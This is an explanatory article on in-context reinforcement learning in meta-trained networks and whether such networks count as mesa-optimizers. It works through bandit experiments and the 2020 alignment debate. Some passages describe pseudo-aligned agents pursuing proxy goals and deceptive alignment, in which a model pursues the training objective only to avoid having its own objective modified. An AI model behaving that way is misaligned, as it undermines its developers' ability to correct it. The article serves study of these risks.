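# In-context reinforcement learning as a concrete case of learned optimization

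## Two kinds of learning and the idea of a learned optimizer

In-context reinforcement learning occurs when a neural network improves through trial, error and reward while its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. The network improves because its input or memory holds a record of its earlier actions and rewards, which changes what it does next. Research on this kind of learning goes back to 2016, when researchers wanted agents that could adapt quickly to new tasks. It has since drawn attention from researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. They have long argued that training could produce a network that is itself an optimizer with its own objective. A network that runs its own trial-and-error learning is among the closest existing things to such an optimizer.

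### Policy, reward, return and episode

In reinforcement learning, an agent picks actions and an environment responds to them. According to OpenAI's primer *Part 1*, the agent receives an observation and a reward at each step, where the reward is a number that indicates how good or bad the current state is.

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy task in which an agent starts at the centre of a circle and must reach a goal on the rim without knowing where it is. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 on the step when it reaches the goal and 0 on every other step. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action, here a direction to move in, based on what it observes. The rule usually gives a probability for each action. An *episode* is one run, from the centre until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps. The *return* is the sum of the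 rewards in an episode, often discounted so that a reward after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the return is about 0.59 if the agent reaches the goal after 5 steps and about 0.21 if it takes 15. The aim of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which on this circle means the shortest path.

### Changing the weights, or changing what the network remembers

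In most modern systems the policy is a neural network with weights θ. The usual way to improve it is to run some episodes, work out how a small change to each weight would affect the result, and shift all the weights a little in the better direction:

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

Here L is a loss (lower is better), ∇L is its slope with respect to the weights, and α is the size of the step. This method, called gradient descent, stores what is learned from experience in θ, so the episodes themselves can be discarded. It is slow, and Beck and colleagues note that a standard algorithm may need hundreds of thousands of interactions to learn a single goal position from scratch.

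The other kind of learning leaves θ unchanged. A network also has *activations*, the temporary values it computes from its current input, and these change at every step. If the input includes a context C, a record of what has happened so far, then the policy is π(a | o, C), the probability of action a given observation o and context C. As C grows, behaviour can change even though the weights stay the same. On the circle, an agent of this kind might search along the rim in its first episode, find the goal in the north-east, and walk straight there in the second. *Reward Is Enough* (2025), a paper on language models that improve from rewards in their prompts, argues that because the parameters are fixed, any such improvement can come only from the growing context.

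This requires memory, which the two main kinds of network store differently. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers of fixed length, and updates it with the new input at every step. Because the length is fixed, the network has to compress the past. For the circle, the hidden state would only need to record which stretches of the rim the agent has searched and where it found the goal. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, keeps the earlier inputs in a context window and reads them again each time it produces an output. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, describes the same trade-off for agents in general: storing the full history is simplest but takes time and space, so designers usually use a compact state.

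*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of a neighbouring branch of the field, treats the hidden state and the context window as two forms of the agent's memory. It adds that this memory resets only at the end of a trial, which consists of all the episodes an agent spends on one task. If the memory reset after each episode, the agent on the circle would have to search the rim again every time.

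An agent that has to find out which task it is in also needs to see its reward, since the reward function is part of what it does not know. Beck and colleagues therefore include the previous action and the previous reward in the network's input. In ordinary reinforcement learning the network does not have to see its reward, because the reward goes to the training algorithm, which adjusts the weights from outside. The *observed reward* is the reward value the network receives as input. An experimenter can make it differ from the true payoff, for example by feeding in a 1 when the agent earned nothing.

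Learning happens at two levels. *Outer training*, usually gradient descent, sets the network's weights. The *inner learner* is whatever process in the trained network improves its behaviour from experience after that training. *Meta-reinforcement learning* produces inner learners by using reinforcement learning to train a network on many tasks, drawn from a *task distribution*, so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Beck and colleagues imagine a robot cook that trains in many kitchens and then only has to find out where the pots are in an unfamiliar one. According to *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), when the network is recurrent, the inner algorithm runs in its activation dynamics, keeps learning when the weights are frozen, and can have very different properties from the outer algorithm that trained the network.

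The mathematical distinction between weights and context is less sharp than this suggests. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) study a transformer block made up of an attention layer followed by a small ordinary network. They prove that running the block with a context gives the same output as running it without one after a particular low-rank change (a simple, restricted edit) to the small network's weights. Context therefore acts as if it had changed some of the weights, but the stored weights stay the same and the effect ends when the context is cleared. The practical difference is where experience is kept and how long it lasts.

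The two kinds of learning may also extend to new cases differently. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports that transformers tended to generalize from context by similarity to the examples, and from weights by applying rules. Large models pretrained on language also relied more on rules when generalizing from context, so the difference is not universal.

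### What counts as in-context reinforcement learning

In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the term to agents that solve new tasks without parameter updates by conditioning on context such as their own history. The sign of this is that performance improves as relevant context accumulates. They hypothesize that the network is running a reinforcement learning algorithm when it does this, but they keep that hypothesis separate from the observation.

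*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) gives a more demanding definition, in which the fixed network must use its history to infer something hidden about the task and then choose better actions. This can be tested by giving the network the same observation with two different histories and checking whether its choice shifts in the direction the evidence supports. For example, the agent could be placed at the centre of the circle with a record of having found the goal in the north, then with a record of having found it in the south. An agent that sweeps the rim efficiently regardless of the record fails the test, even if it scores well. The definition includes systems that use recurrent hidden states as well as those that use prompts, but excludes systems that adapt by updating their weights after deployment.

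Ordinary in-context learning, which made language models famous, differs from in-context reinforcement learning. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard case, in which a prompt pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then offers "goodbye" and leaves the French blank. The model has to infer the relation and apply it, using examples that it did not choose and that include the right answers. A reinforcement learner isn't given the right answers, and its experience depends on its own actions. A reward measures how good the agent's action was but doesn't show whether another would have been better, so the agent must sometimes try other actions to find out. If the reward comes late, the agent must also work out which earlier action earned it.

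Lampinen and colleagues nonetheless place both on one spectrum, because in both a model uses earlier parts of a sequence to do better on later parts. It can be hard to tell from outside where a given system falls on that spectrum. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* that language models shown their past attempts and rewards are closer to learning from examples.

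### The 2019 framework

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard vocabulary for learned optimizers. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, policies, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective function represented explicitly inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights, and so is a planning program that compares possible plans. A system can be optimized without being an optimizer. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap. Somebody searched through possible tools to design a cap that keeps water in the bottle, but the cap itself does no searching. An image classifier is generally not an optimizer either, even though gradient descent has optimized it heavily.

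The definition is deliberately about mechanism. Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP that a network with an internal objective and one with a collection of heuristics can behave the same way in training, although they may act quite differently in new conditions. Not everyone accepts explicit search as the criterion, and the 2019 paper acknowledges that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" existed. Unlike in-context reinforcement learning as defined above, being an optimizer in this sense can't be established from behaviour, because a network could pass Run and Ding's test without containing any search.

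The process that selects the weights is the *base optimizer*, and its criterion is the *base objective*, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion it uses in its own search is the *mesa-objective*. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta": one level down instead of one level up.) The word refers to the network as a whole, so it does not imply a little agent lodged somewhere inside. If one assumes that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy by its own criterion, the arrangement comes to two lines:

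θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The base optimizer picks the weights θ whose policy π_θ scores highest on the base objective. That policy is in turn the one that scores highest on the mesa-objective contained in those weights. Training evaluates the mesa-objective only through the policy's behavior, so any mesa-objective that produces good enough behavior on the training tasks can survive.

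Hubinger and colleagues also define a *behavioural objective*, the objective a system appears to optimize. Formally, it is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, would recover. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, so finding one is not evidence of optimization.

*Inner alignment* is agreement between the mesa-objective and the base objective. It is separate from outer alignment, which is agreement between the base objective and what the programmers wanted. A mesa-optimizer is *robustly aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective across conditions, and *pseudo-aligned* if they agree on the training data but not reliably beyond it.

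In the paper's example, an agent trains in mazes where every door is red. The base objective awards 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, so an objective that awards 1 for reaching anything red gives identical scores. The agent is then moved to mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. It may go to the blue doors, in which case it was robustly aligned. It may go just as skilfully to the red objects, in which case it was pseudo-aligned. Or it may reach neither, which is a failure of competence and reveals little about its goal. Hubinger and colleagues worry about the second case, in which the agent remains capable in the new setting but pursues the wrong objective. More practice in the original mazes would not reliably prevent this, because the two objectives always give the same score there.

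Redness in this example is a proxy. Another example in the paper is a cleaning robot that maximizes the dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well until it finds a potted plant and can collect the soil instead. The most alarming variety is *deceptive alignment*, in which a mesa-optimizer understands the base objective and pursues it during training only to keep its own objective from being modified. This requires some understanding of its own situation, far more than the agent on the circle needs.

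Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, but they singled out meta-learning as the research closest to producing it and named two 2016 projects, RL² and work by Wang and co-authors. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a network that stores state across episodes, and could therefore learn over longer periods, as "currently completely hypothetical". Yet the 2016 agents already kept their memory from one episode to the next within a trial. The remarks are consistent only if a whole trial counts as a single episode, which is how Beck and colleagues treat it in their formal account.

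### Three questions

Applying this framework to a network that learns in context raises three questions. One is which objective the inner learner pursues. Outer training selected the network's weights by true return, but after training the network has access only to the observed reward. Suppose an experimenter reports a reward of 1 at a spot on the rim where the true reward is 0. If the agent keeps going back, it may be pursuing the reported reward. If it doesn't, its weights may encode a fixed notion of what a goal looks like, as with the red doors.

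Another is whether goals can form without any change to the weights. In the 2019 account, outer training determines the mesa-objective, and the trained network's actions then depend on that objective rather than on the base objective. An inner learner that learns from experience which outcomes are worth reaching stores this information in its activations. This could be a new goal or only a new belief about how to satisfy an old one, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

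The last question is whether researchers can study these networks as a model of learned optimizers in general. The networks are attractive for this because researchers can easily retrain them, inspect their activations and feed them false rewards. But the people who built them wanted an inner learner and chose the training tasks to get one, whereas much of the 2019 worry was about optimization that nobody intended.

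## Why training on many tasks produces a learner inside the network

Two groups independently built networks of this kind in 2016. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) noted that a leading system of the time needed tens of thousands of episodes to master an Atari game, the equivalent of nearly 40 days of non-stop play, while a human player needed two hours. They attributed the difference to prior knowledge, and proposed that a network could acquire both the knowledge and a fast way of learning by training on many tasks. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) arrived at nearly the same design at DeepMind. Neither group wrote the inner learning rule, but both chose the inputs, the memory and the tasks so that such a rule would be useful.

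### From random tasks to frozen weights

Each trial starts with a task drawn at random from the task distribution. The network receives the current observation and its last action and reward, but not the identity of the task. Duan and colleagues add a flag that marks the end of an episode, and Wang and colleagues add the step number in some experiments.

The hidden state resets only between trials. (Wang and colleagues use the word "episode" for the whole encounter with one task, so their rule of resetting at each episode is the same arrangement.)

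Outer training adjusts the weights θ to maximize the expected return over whole trials:

J(θ) = E over M ~ ρ of E[ Σ γ^t r_t | M, π_θ ]

Here ρ is the task distribution, M is the task drawn from it, and the sum runs over every step of the trial. Because the sum covers all the episodes in a trial, an agent that spends a slow first episode finding the goal can make up the lost reward in the second. Both groups maximized this quantity with general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithms that contain nothing specific to learning to learn.

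After training, the researchers freeze θ and test the network on new tasks, so any improvement within a trial has to come from the hidden state.

### Two arms and two pulls

A small example shows why outer training favours a network that learns. A bandit is a row of slot-machine arms, each of which pays 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise. Suppose each task is a bandit with two arms, and the player gets two pulls. For each new task, each arm's probability of paying 1 is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

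A player who ignores the results earns 1/2 per pull on average, whichever arms it picks, and so 1 in total. Now suppose that the player stays with an arm after a success and switches after a failure. The first pull still earns 1/2. A success is more likely to come from a good arm than from a bad one, so it raises the expected success rate of that arm:

E[p²] / E[p] = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

Half of all trials begin with a success, so staying contributes 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The other half begin with a failure, and the player moves to an untried arm with an expected rate of 1/2, which contributes 1/4. The total is

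1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 13/12

or about 1.08. No rule does better. After a failure the first arm's expected rate is only 1/3, so staying would be worse than switching, and after a success switching would exchange 2/3 for 1/2. The gain is small because one pull's worth of information serves only one further pull. A player who knew from the start which arm was better would average 4/3, and longer trials let a learner get closer to that standard.

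Outer training can find the rule for responding to results because its updates average over many tasks. Suppose a network sometimes stays with the same arm after a success and sometimes switches. Over thousands of tasks, staying yields an average reward of 2/3 on the next pull and switching yields 1/2, so the updates make staying more likely. After a failure, switching yields more on average, so the updates make switching more likely. They don't reinforce a fixed preference for the left arm, because that preference gains reward in tasks where the left arm is better and loses as much in the others.

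With more pulls the network needs to track more. For independent arms the relevant statistics are the number of successes s and failures f on each arm, which give an expected success rate of (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). The order of the results does not matter. The number of pulls left does, because an untried arm may be worth a test with 90 pulls to go but has no informational value on the last one. Four counts and a clock are therefore enough for two arms, and the hidden state can store them in any form that lets the network act on them. (Trained networks do come to resemble the ideal calculation in structure, as Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues found in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*.)

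The same argument holds well beyond bandits. A problem is *partially observed* when something that affects the outcome is hidden from the agent, and here the hidden thing is the task itself. The agent's best estimate of it combines the task distribution with the evidence so far:

P(M | history) ∝ ρ(M) × P(observations and rewards so far | M, actions taken)

The best action depends on this estimate, and therefore on history. Duan and colleagues trace the idea to the control theorist A. A. Feldbaum, who pointed out in 1960 that one can in principle compute the best policy for such a problem exactly, though this is usually impractical. *RL²* replaces the exact computation with training. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) also recasts meta-reinforcement learning as a partially observed problem.

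As Duan and colleagues state, the argument requires that different tasks call for different behaviour. If the left arm were the better one in every task, always choosing it would be optimal, and outer training would not favour a learner. The argument also concerns only the best policy. Whether a particular training run comes close to that policy has to be tested by experiment.

### What the trained networks could do

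Duan and colleagues trained the network on bandits like the one above, with 5, 10 or 50 arms, and averaged the total reward over 1,000 test bandits. They compared it with human-designed bandit algorithms, including the Gittins index, which gives each arm a score that includes the value of finding out more about it. The index is optimal for endless play in which later rewards count for less, so another method can slightly beat it when the number of pulls is limited. The last column below is calculated from the average success rate of the best of k arms, which is k/(k + 1).

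| Bandit | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² network | Best arm known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 90.9 |
| 5 arms, 500 pulls | 249.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 | 416.7 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 | 490.2 |

The network performs about as well as the Gittins index except on the largest problem. To find out why it did worse there, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture to imitate recorded play by the Gittins method, and it matched the Gittins score. The architecture could evidently represent the better algorithm, but outer reinforcement learning had not produced it.

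Their next tasks were small random worlds with 10 states, 5 actions and episodes of 10 steps. When the agent had 10 episodes in each world, the network earned 156.2, against 150.2 for the best designed algorithm and 100.1 for random action. With 100 episodes, the best designed algorithm earned more than the network, 1,973.9 against 1,913.7. Duan and colleagues suggest that in short trials it helps to switch early from exploring to exploiting, because ten episodes are too few to estimate each world's 140 unknown quantities. The network, unlike the designed algorithms, had trained on exactly that situation.

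In the third set of tasks, the agent saw only images from inside a maze and had to find a target that stayed in the same place for the whole trial. In small mazes it had never seen, its successful episodes averaged 52.4 steps the first time and 39.1 the second. The second episode took no more steps than the first in 91.7% of small mazes and 71.4% of larger ones. Sometimes the agent found the target and then searched for it again from scratch in the next episode. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between training runs.

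Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks with a structure that a learner could exploit, but they began with the plain two-armed bandit. They trained a network of 48 recurrent units on 20,000 tasks of 100 pulls each, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 new tasks. It lost less reward than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index. These scores average the best 5 of 100 hyperparameter settings, so they describe good runs. When the researchers removed only the reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance. The two-pull calculation predicts this, because without a record of rewards the network has no way to tell which arm is better.

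They then linked the arms, so that one arm's success rate was always 1 minus the other's. In one version the rates were 0.25 and 0.75, and only their order was unknown. This makes the problem much simpler, because a success on the left and a failure on the right are equally good evidence for the left arm, so one running total replaces the four counts. Networks trained on linked arms did about as well on them as the Gittins index and better than a network trained on independent arms, but they did worse on independent arms. One possible reason is that when both arms are poor, each failure on one looks like evidence for the other, so a player who follows the running total keeps switching between them.

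The specialization was only partial. Networks trained on rates of 0.25 and 0.75 did at least as well on the harder case of 0.4 and 0.6 as networks trained on that case. Networks trained only on the harder case transferred poorly to the easier ones.

Another experiment tested whether the inner learner would give up immediate reward to gain information. Each trial had eleven arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the arm that gave 5. Pulling the eleventh arm first gives 0.55 on average, less than the 1.4 from a random choice among the other ten. But it makes the remaining four pulls worth 5 each, for an average total of 20.55, whereas trying the ten arms one by one until finding the best one averages 11. The trained network pulled the informative arm once and then the best arm.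 The base objective covers the whole trial, so outer training can reinforce a first pull that gives less immediate reward.

The learned procedure could also change its own speed. In a bandit whose success rates drifted, quickly in some trials and slowly in others, Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning rule to the network's choices:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the estimated value of an arm, and α is the learning rate, the share of the gap between the actual and estimated reward that is added to the estimate. The fitted α was higher when the rates drifted quickly. The network could infer the speed of drift only from its rewards in that trial. The rule was an approximation, and the fit improved when the researchers allowed for occasional choices that the rule could not explain.

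The most suggestive result came from the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to separate two kinds of learning. Action A leads to room 1 three quarters of the time and to room 2 otherwise, and action B does the reverse. One room gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Suppose the agent picks B, lands in room 1 by the less likely route and receives a reward. A *model-free* learner, which strengthens actions that were followed by reward, will pick B again. A *model-based* learner, which uses knowledge of where actions lead, will switch to A. The network switched, although the algorithm that trained it was model-free. Wang and colleagues caution that a model-free system can show the same pattern if its internal state represents the task in a convenient way, and they suspect that their network worked like this.

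They also adapted an experiment that Harry Harlow ran with monkeys in 1949. The agent repeatedly chooses between two unfamiliar images, which swap sides at random. One image gives a reward of 1 and the other a reward of -1. The first choice is a guess. With images that had never appeared in training, successful networks chose correctly from the second choice on, whether the guess had been right or wrong. But only 43% of training runs reached that level with the larger architecture, and 26% with the smaller one.

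### The 2018 paper and its three conditions

Much of the same team went on to propose that the brain works in this way. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) suggest that dopamine, a chemical signal long associated with reward, trains the prefrontal cortex by adjusting its connections, and that the cortex then learns each new task through its changing activity. They base the theory on three conditions:

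- the system is a recurrent network, whose memory receives information about recent actions and rewards;
- reinforcement learning sets its weights;
- it faces a series of related tasks, not just one.

They describe these conditions as jointly sufficient for a second learning algorithm to emerge.

In six simulations, all with weights fixed at test, the model reproduced findings from humans, monkeys and rodents. In one, a version of the drifting bandit, the model learned faster when payoffs were unstable, as people do, and about 37% of its units tracked how unstable the payoffs were. Its inner learning rates were orders of magnitude higher than the outer rate of 0.00005. In another simulation, the model received a *reward prediction error*, the difference between actual and expected reward, in place of the reward. Artificially raising or lowering that input, with the weights still fixed, moved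 the model's choices toward or away from a lever, as stimulating or blocking dopamine does in animals.

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) says the model explains a range of findings and cites later experimental support. A match in behaviour does not show that the brain uses the same mechanism, but judging the three conditions does not require settling that question.

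Calling the three conditions sufficient is too strong if it means that the effect will appear every time. All 50 training runs in the 2018 version of Harlow's task met the conditions, but only 14 reached top performance. The conditions also leave two requirements implicit. The tasks have to conflict, as Duan and colleagues noted, and a trial has to last long enough for information from early steps to be useful later. For example, a bandit task with one pull per trial would meet all three conditions but produce no learner.

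The conditions are also not all necessary as stated. Duan and colleagues' imitator learned a bandit algorithm without any reinforcement in its training. The network needs memory, but it doesn't have to be recurrent, since a transformer can reread its history from the context window. The history-dependence argument requires a record of actions and outcomes, an outer objective that rewards using the record well, and tasks that differ in ways the record can reveal.

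There is some mathematical support for the claim that ordinary training leads to such learners. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simplified transformer that has to predict how much reward will follow from a given state. With certain weights, each layer of the network carries out one step of temporal difference learning, a standard algorithm that corrects an estimate by comparing it with the next reward plus the next estimate:

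w_(l+1) = w_l + Σ_i (R_(i+1) + γ w_l·φ_(i+1) − w_l·φ_i) φ_i

Here φ_i is a list of numbers that describes state i, R is a reward, and w_l is the set of value estimates after layer l. w_l exists only in the activations. Wang, Chandra and Zhang prove that the predictions approach the true values as the number of layers grows, and that no other weights achieve a lower training loss than these.

The result covers only prediction, not the choice of actions. Other weights might reach the same minimum by different means. Proving that a minimum exists also does not show that training will reach it, although the researchers did see these weights emerge in small experiments. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) extends the approach to a network that writes out intermediate steps, each of which performs one more update. It still describes theory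 about networks trained by reinforcement as much less developed than theory about those trained by imitation.

### Why one learning loop forms inside another

In 2020 the prefrontal cortex paper started a debate among alignment researchers. It seemed odd that a reinforcement learning algorithm would produce another one inside the network, when the network could have just learned which actions were good. The researchers proposed several explanations, and the experiments are relevant to all of them.

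One possible reason an inner learner forms is that outer rewards may be too sparse. If the training algorithm rarely sees a reward, a network that generated its own, more frequent signal could learn faster. This matters for alignment because the network's own reward could differ from the real one. The 2016 experiments give this explanation little support. Inner learners formed without difficulty on bandit tasks, which give feedback on every pull. Those networks also fell to chance when they lost the reward input, so they were not relying on a reward signal they generated themselves. In the mazes, where rewards were sparse, Duan and colleagues listed the sparsity as one of the things that made outer training hard.

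Slow weight updates are a better candidate explanation for the inner learner. Gradient descent may need many steps to change a network's preferred arm, while a hidden state can change completely after one reward. The gap between the learning rates in the 2018 model fits this account. But an inner learner would still be useful if the outer algorithm were faster, because weights carry over from task to task. An update that stored "the left arm is good" would be wrong in about half of the tasks that followed. The hidden state avoids this problem because it resets between tasks, when the old information stops being useful.

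A related explanation is timing. The outer algorithm can learn from an action only after the network has taken it. If a good second pull depends on the result of the first, something has to process that result before the second pull. In Duan and colleagues' bandit experiments, the training algorithm used batches of 250,000, far larger than a single trial, so only the hidden state could do this. Critics correctly pointed out that this is a fact about particular algorithms, since a designer could update the weights after every step. So timing explains these experiments but doesn't show that an inner learner is inevitable. Even with constant updates, the problem of carrying old answers into new tasks would remain.

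The explanation with the most direct evidence is specialization. A general-purpose algorithm has to handle any task it is given, while an inner learner only has to handle tasks from its training distribution and can rely on what those tasks have in common. Over thousands of tasks, outer training had already taught one network that its arms were linked and another which arm was informative, since that was the same in every task. Neither network had to learn these facts again in each new trial. The drawback is that the networks trained on linked arms perform poorly on independent arms.

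Specialization also makes it less clear how much learning goes on inside the network. The bandit with rates of 0.25 and 0.75 has only two possible tasks, so a running total that detects which one is present is enough. Moeini and colleagues report a hypothesis that many early networks worked in roughly this way, identifying the training tasks most similar to the current one and acting accordingly. That would explain why they did well only on tasks close to those they had trained on. Newer networks trained with similar algorithms generalize further, and Moeini and colleagues list the reason as an open problem. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a more basic doubt, objecting that a policy's dependence on its history is not evidence of search. The running total, for example, depends on history but involves no search, since it only goes up or down by one after each pull and its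 sign determines which arm to pull next.

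## When an inner learner counts as an optimizer

Adam Scholl, whose summary of the prefrontal cortex work started the 2020 debate, called its network a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization. The reasoning behind that judgement has four steps:

1. The network's performance improves while its weights are fixed.
2. So something in its activations is learning.
3. Learning from reward is a form of optimization, so the network is an optimizer.
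4. Outer training produced this optimizer, so it is a mesa-optimizer.

The bandit and maze experiments support the first step. The other steps depend on how you define "learning", "optimizer" and "mesa", and people in the debate used all three words differently.

### Learning, modelling and recognizing a task

The alignment researcher Abram Demski examined the second step in 2020 with a series of examples in which a system with fixed weights forecasts the weather in a usually sunny place. In the first, rain always lasts exactly two days, so after one rainy day the system forecasts another. It is only using a fact stored in its weights. In the second, rainy spells vary in length, and rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely. A single rainy day now improves the next day's forecast, which looks a little like learning from one example. In the third, each further day of rain also makes the spell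 more likely to continue, so the forecasts keep improving as rainy days accumulate. A short table of probabilities, one for each length of spell, would forecast just as well.

In the last example, the rules change over time. Sometimes rain and sun alternate, sometimes long spells become more likely to end, and sometimes the weather repeats a pattern such as rain, rain, sun. To forecast well, the system has to work out the current rule from recent days, and it starts to resemble a general-purpose learning algorithm. Demski argued that improvement with frozen weights appears well before this stage. Until then, the system is only a good *conditional model*, one that predicts or acts well given its input without necessarily containing a general learning procedure.

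Demski also described *task location*, in which a system recognizes which of its known tasks it is facing. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did arithmetic better after seeing a few worked examples. He thought the model was more likely using the examples to recognize that the task was arithmetic than to learn how to add. He reserved the term "mesa-learner" for a system that has learned a general way of learning, which can exploit very general regularities.

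Demski said he had no idea which description fitted the reinforcement learning experiments. The bandit with success rates of 0.25 and 0.75 looks like task location, because there are only two tasks to tell apart. The bandit with independent arms is harder to classify. After s successes and f failures on an arm, its ideal player estimates that arm's success rate as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), where the added 1 and 2 come from the uniform distribution of rates in training. That makes it a conditional model fitted to one task distribution, but a statistician would also call the formula learning from data. Demski accepted that the boundary was fuzzy and expected larger systems to move toward general learning. The second step therefore holds if "learning" means any useful response to experience, but that sense is too weak to support the third step.

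### What behaviour can show about search

The third step has to meet the 2019 definition, which requires internal search. Shah argued that if "mesa-optimization" just means that a trained policy adapts without gradient descent, then any intelligent system trained by reinforcement will show it, because good policies in partially observed problems are already known to depend on history. A network that plays Pong responds to the position of the ball, and a bandit network responds to which arms have given rewards, so confirming this should not change anyone's expectations. If the term instead means that the weights encode a search algorithm, he argued, the experiments provide almost no evidence for it, because they measured only how well the network performed. Shah was content to call the result a learning algorithm, but he objected to treating it as a reason to expect search.

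Hubinger agreed that the result showed nothing about the network's internal structure and so was not really evidence of mesa-optimization. He pointed out that the 2019 paper had deliberately taken no position on whether existing systems were mesa-optimizers, because it was hard to tell whether a network was running a search.

Scholl found this hard to reconcile with the same paper's remark that the two 2016 projects seemed closest to producing mesa-optimizers. But the two statements are compatible, because a system can be the best available candidate while its inner workings remain unknown. Hubinger and colleagues reported the 2016 researchers' claims to have produced networks with their own learning procedures, but did not endorse those claims.

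Scholl had other arguments. He noted that the researchers themselves had drawn conclusions about the algorithm from behaviour, using the two-step task to test for planning. Suppose room 1 is the room that usually pays. A planner would work out the chance of a reward for each action:

A: 3/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.70

B: 1/4 × 0.9 + 3/4 × 0.1 = 0.30

A network that compares plans would choose A when room 1 seems to be giving rewards, because A usually leads to room 1. But if that holds throughout training, the weights can store the rule "if room 1 seems to be giving rewards, choose A". A network that follows this rule makes the same choices without comparing plans, and Wang and colleagues suspected a similar explanation. An experimenter could try to tell the two apart by swapping which room each action usually leads to after training and letting the network observe the change. A planner that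 learns from experience where each action leads would adjust, while a network with the stored rule would keep choosing A when room 1 seemed to be giving rewards.

Scholl also could not see how a network could reliably find targets in mazes without doing something that deserved to be called search. An agent that follows a single path through the corridors until it sees the target is searching in the everyday sense, but the 2019 definition requires the network to compare possible paths internally.

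His last argument was that if the prefrontal cortex is a learner of this kind and also performs search, then learning algorithms may tend to produce searchers at larger scale, even if the small networks contain none. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on a theory of the brain that the simulations don't establish.

Behaviour can still reveal something about internal structure if it is demanding enough. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can accept many different goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals. The agent succeeds at each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. They prove that an observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

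√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.075.

The method is to have the agent choose between two goals. Both involve trying the action many times, but one requires the outcome to occur at most k times and the other requires it to occur more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one goal, and a competent agent will usually pick the one it is more likely to achieve. The value of k at which its choice switches indicates the probability that the action produces the outcome. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and to agents that choose partly at random or have a narrower range of goals.

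So behaviour can sometimes reveal structure. But the theorem is about information and holds for any architecture. A huge table of correct moves would satisfy it without performing any search. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing useful can be recovered from an agent that is competent only at goals it must reach on the next step. The theorem doesn't cover the 2016 bandit networks either, because they don't take goals as input.

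### Would training favour search?

Another way to defend the third step is to argue that outer training tends to produce search. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of this. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of possible policies. Outer training has P bits to spend on an environment with N different situations, each needing its own policy. It can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of optimization for itself in each situation, and it divides the rest among the N situations. The best choice of x is

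x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x))/N + x ]

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) = x², a form chosen only for illustration. The best x is then N/2, as long as x² does not exceed 1,000. With N = 2 situations, the network contributes 1 of the 500.5 bits per situation, and outer training contributes the other 499.5. With 20 situations the network contributes 10 of 55 bits, and with 60 it contributes 30 of about 31.7. The trained network's share therefore grows as the environment becomes more varied.

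The model explains why training on many tasks favours adaptation, but not why that adaptation would involve search. A counter that distinguishes two bandits also halves the set of suitable policies, so it supplies one bit without searching. Hubinger and colleagues' argument for search relies more on compression. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more information to specify than a short program that finds a path through any maze. If training favours simple solutions, it may therefore produce the program.

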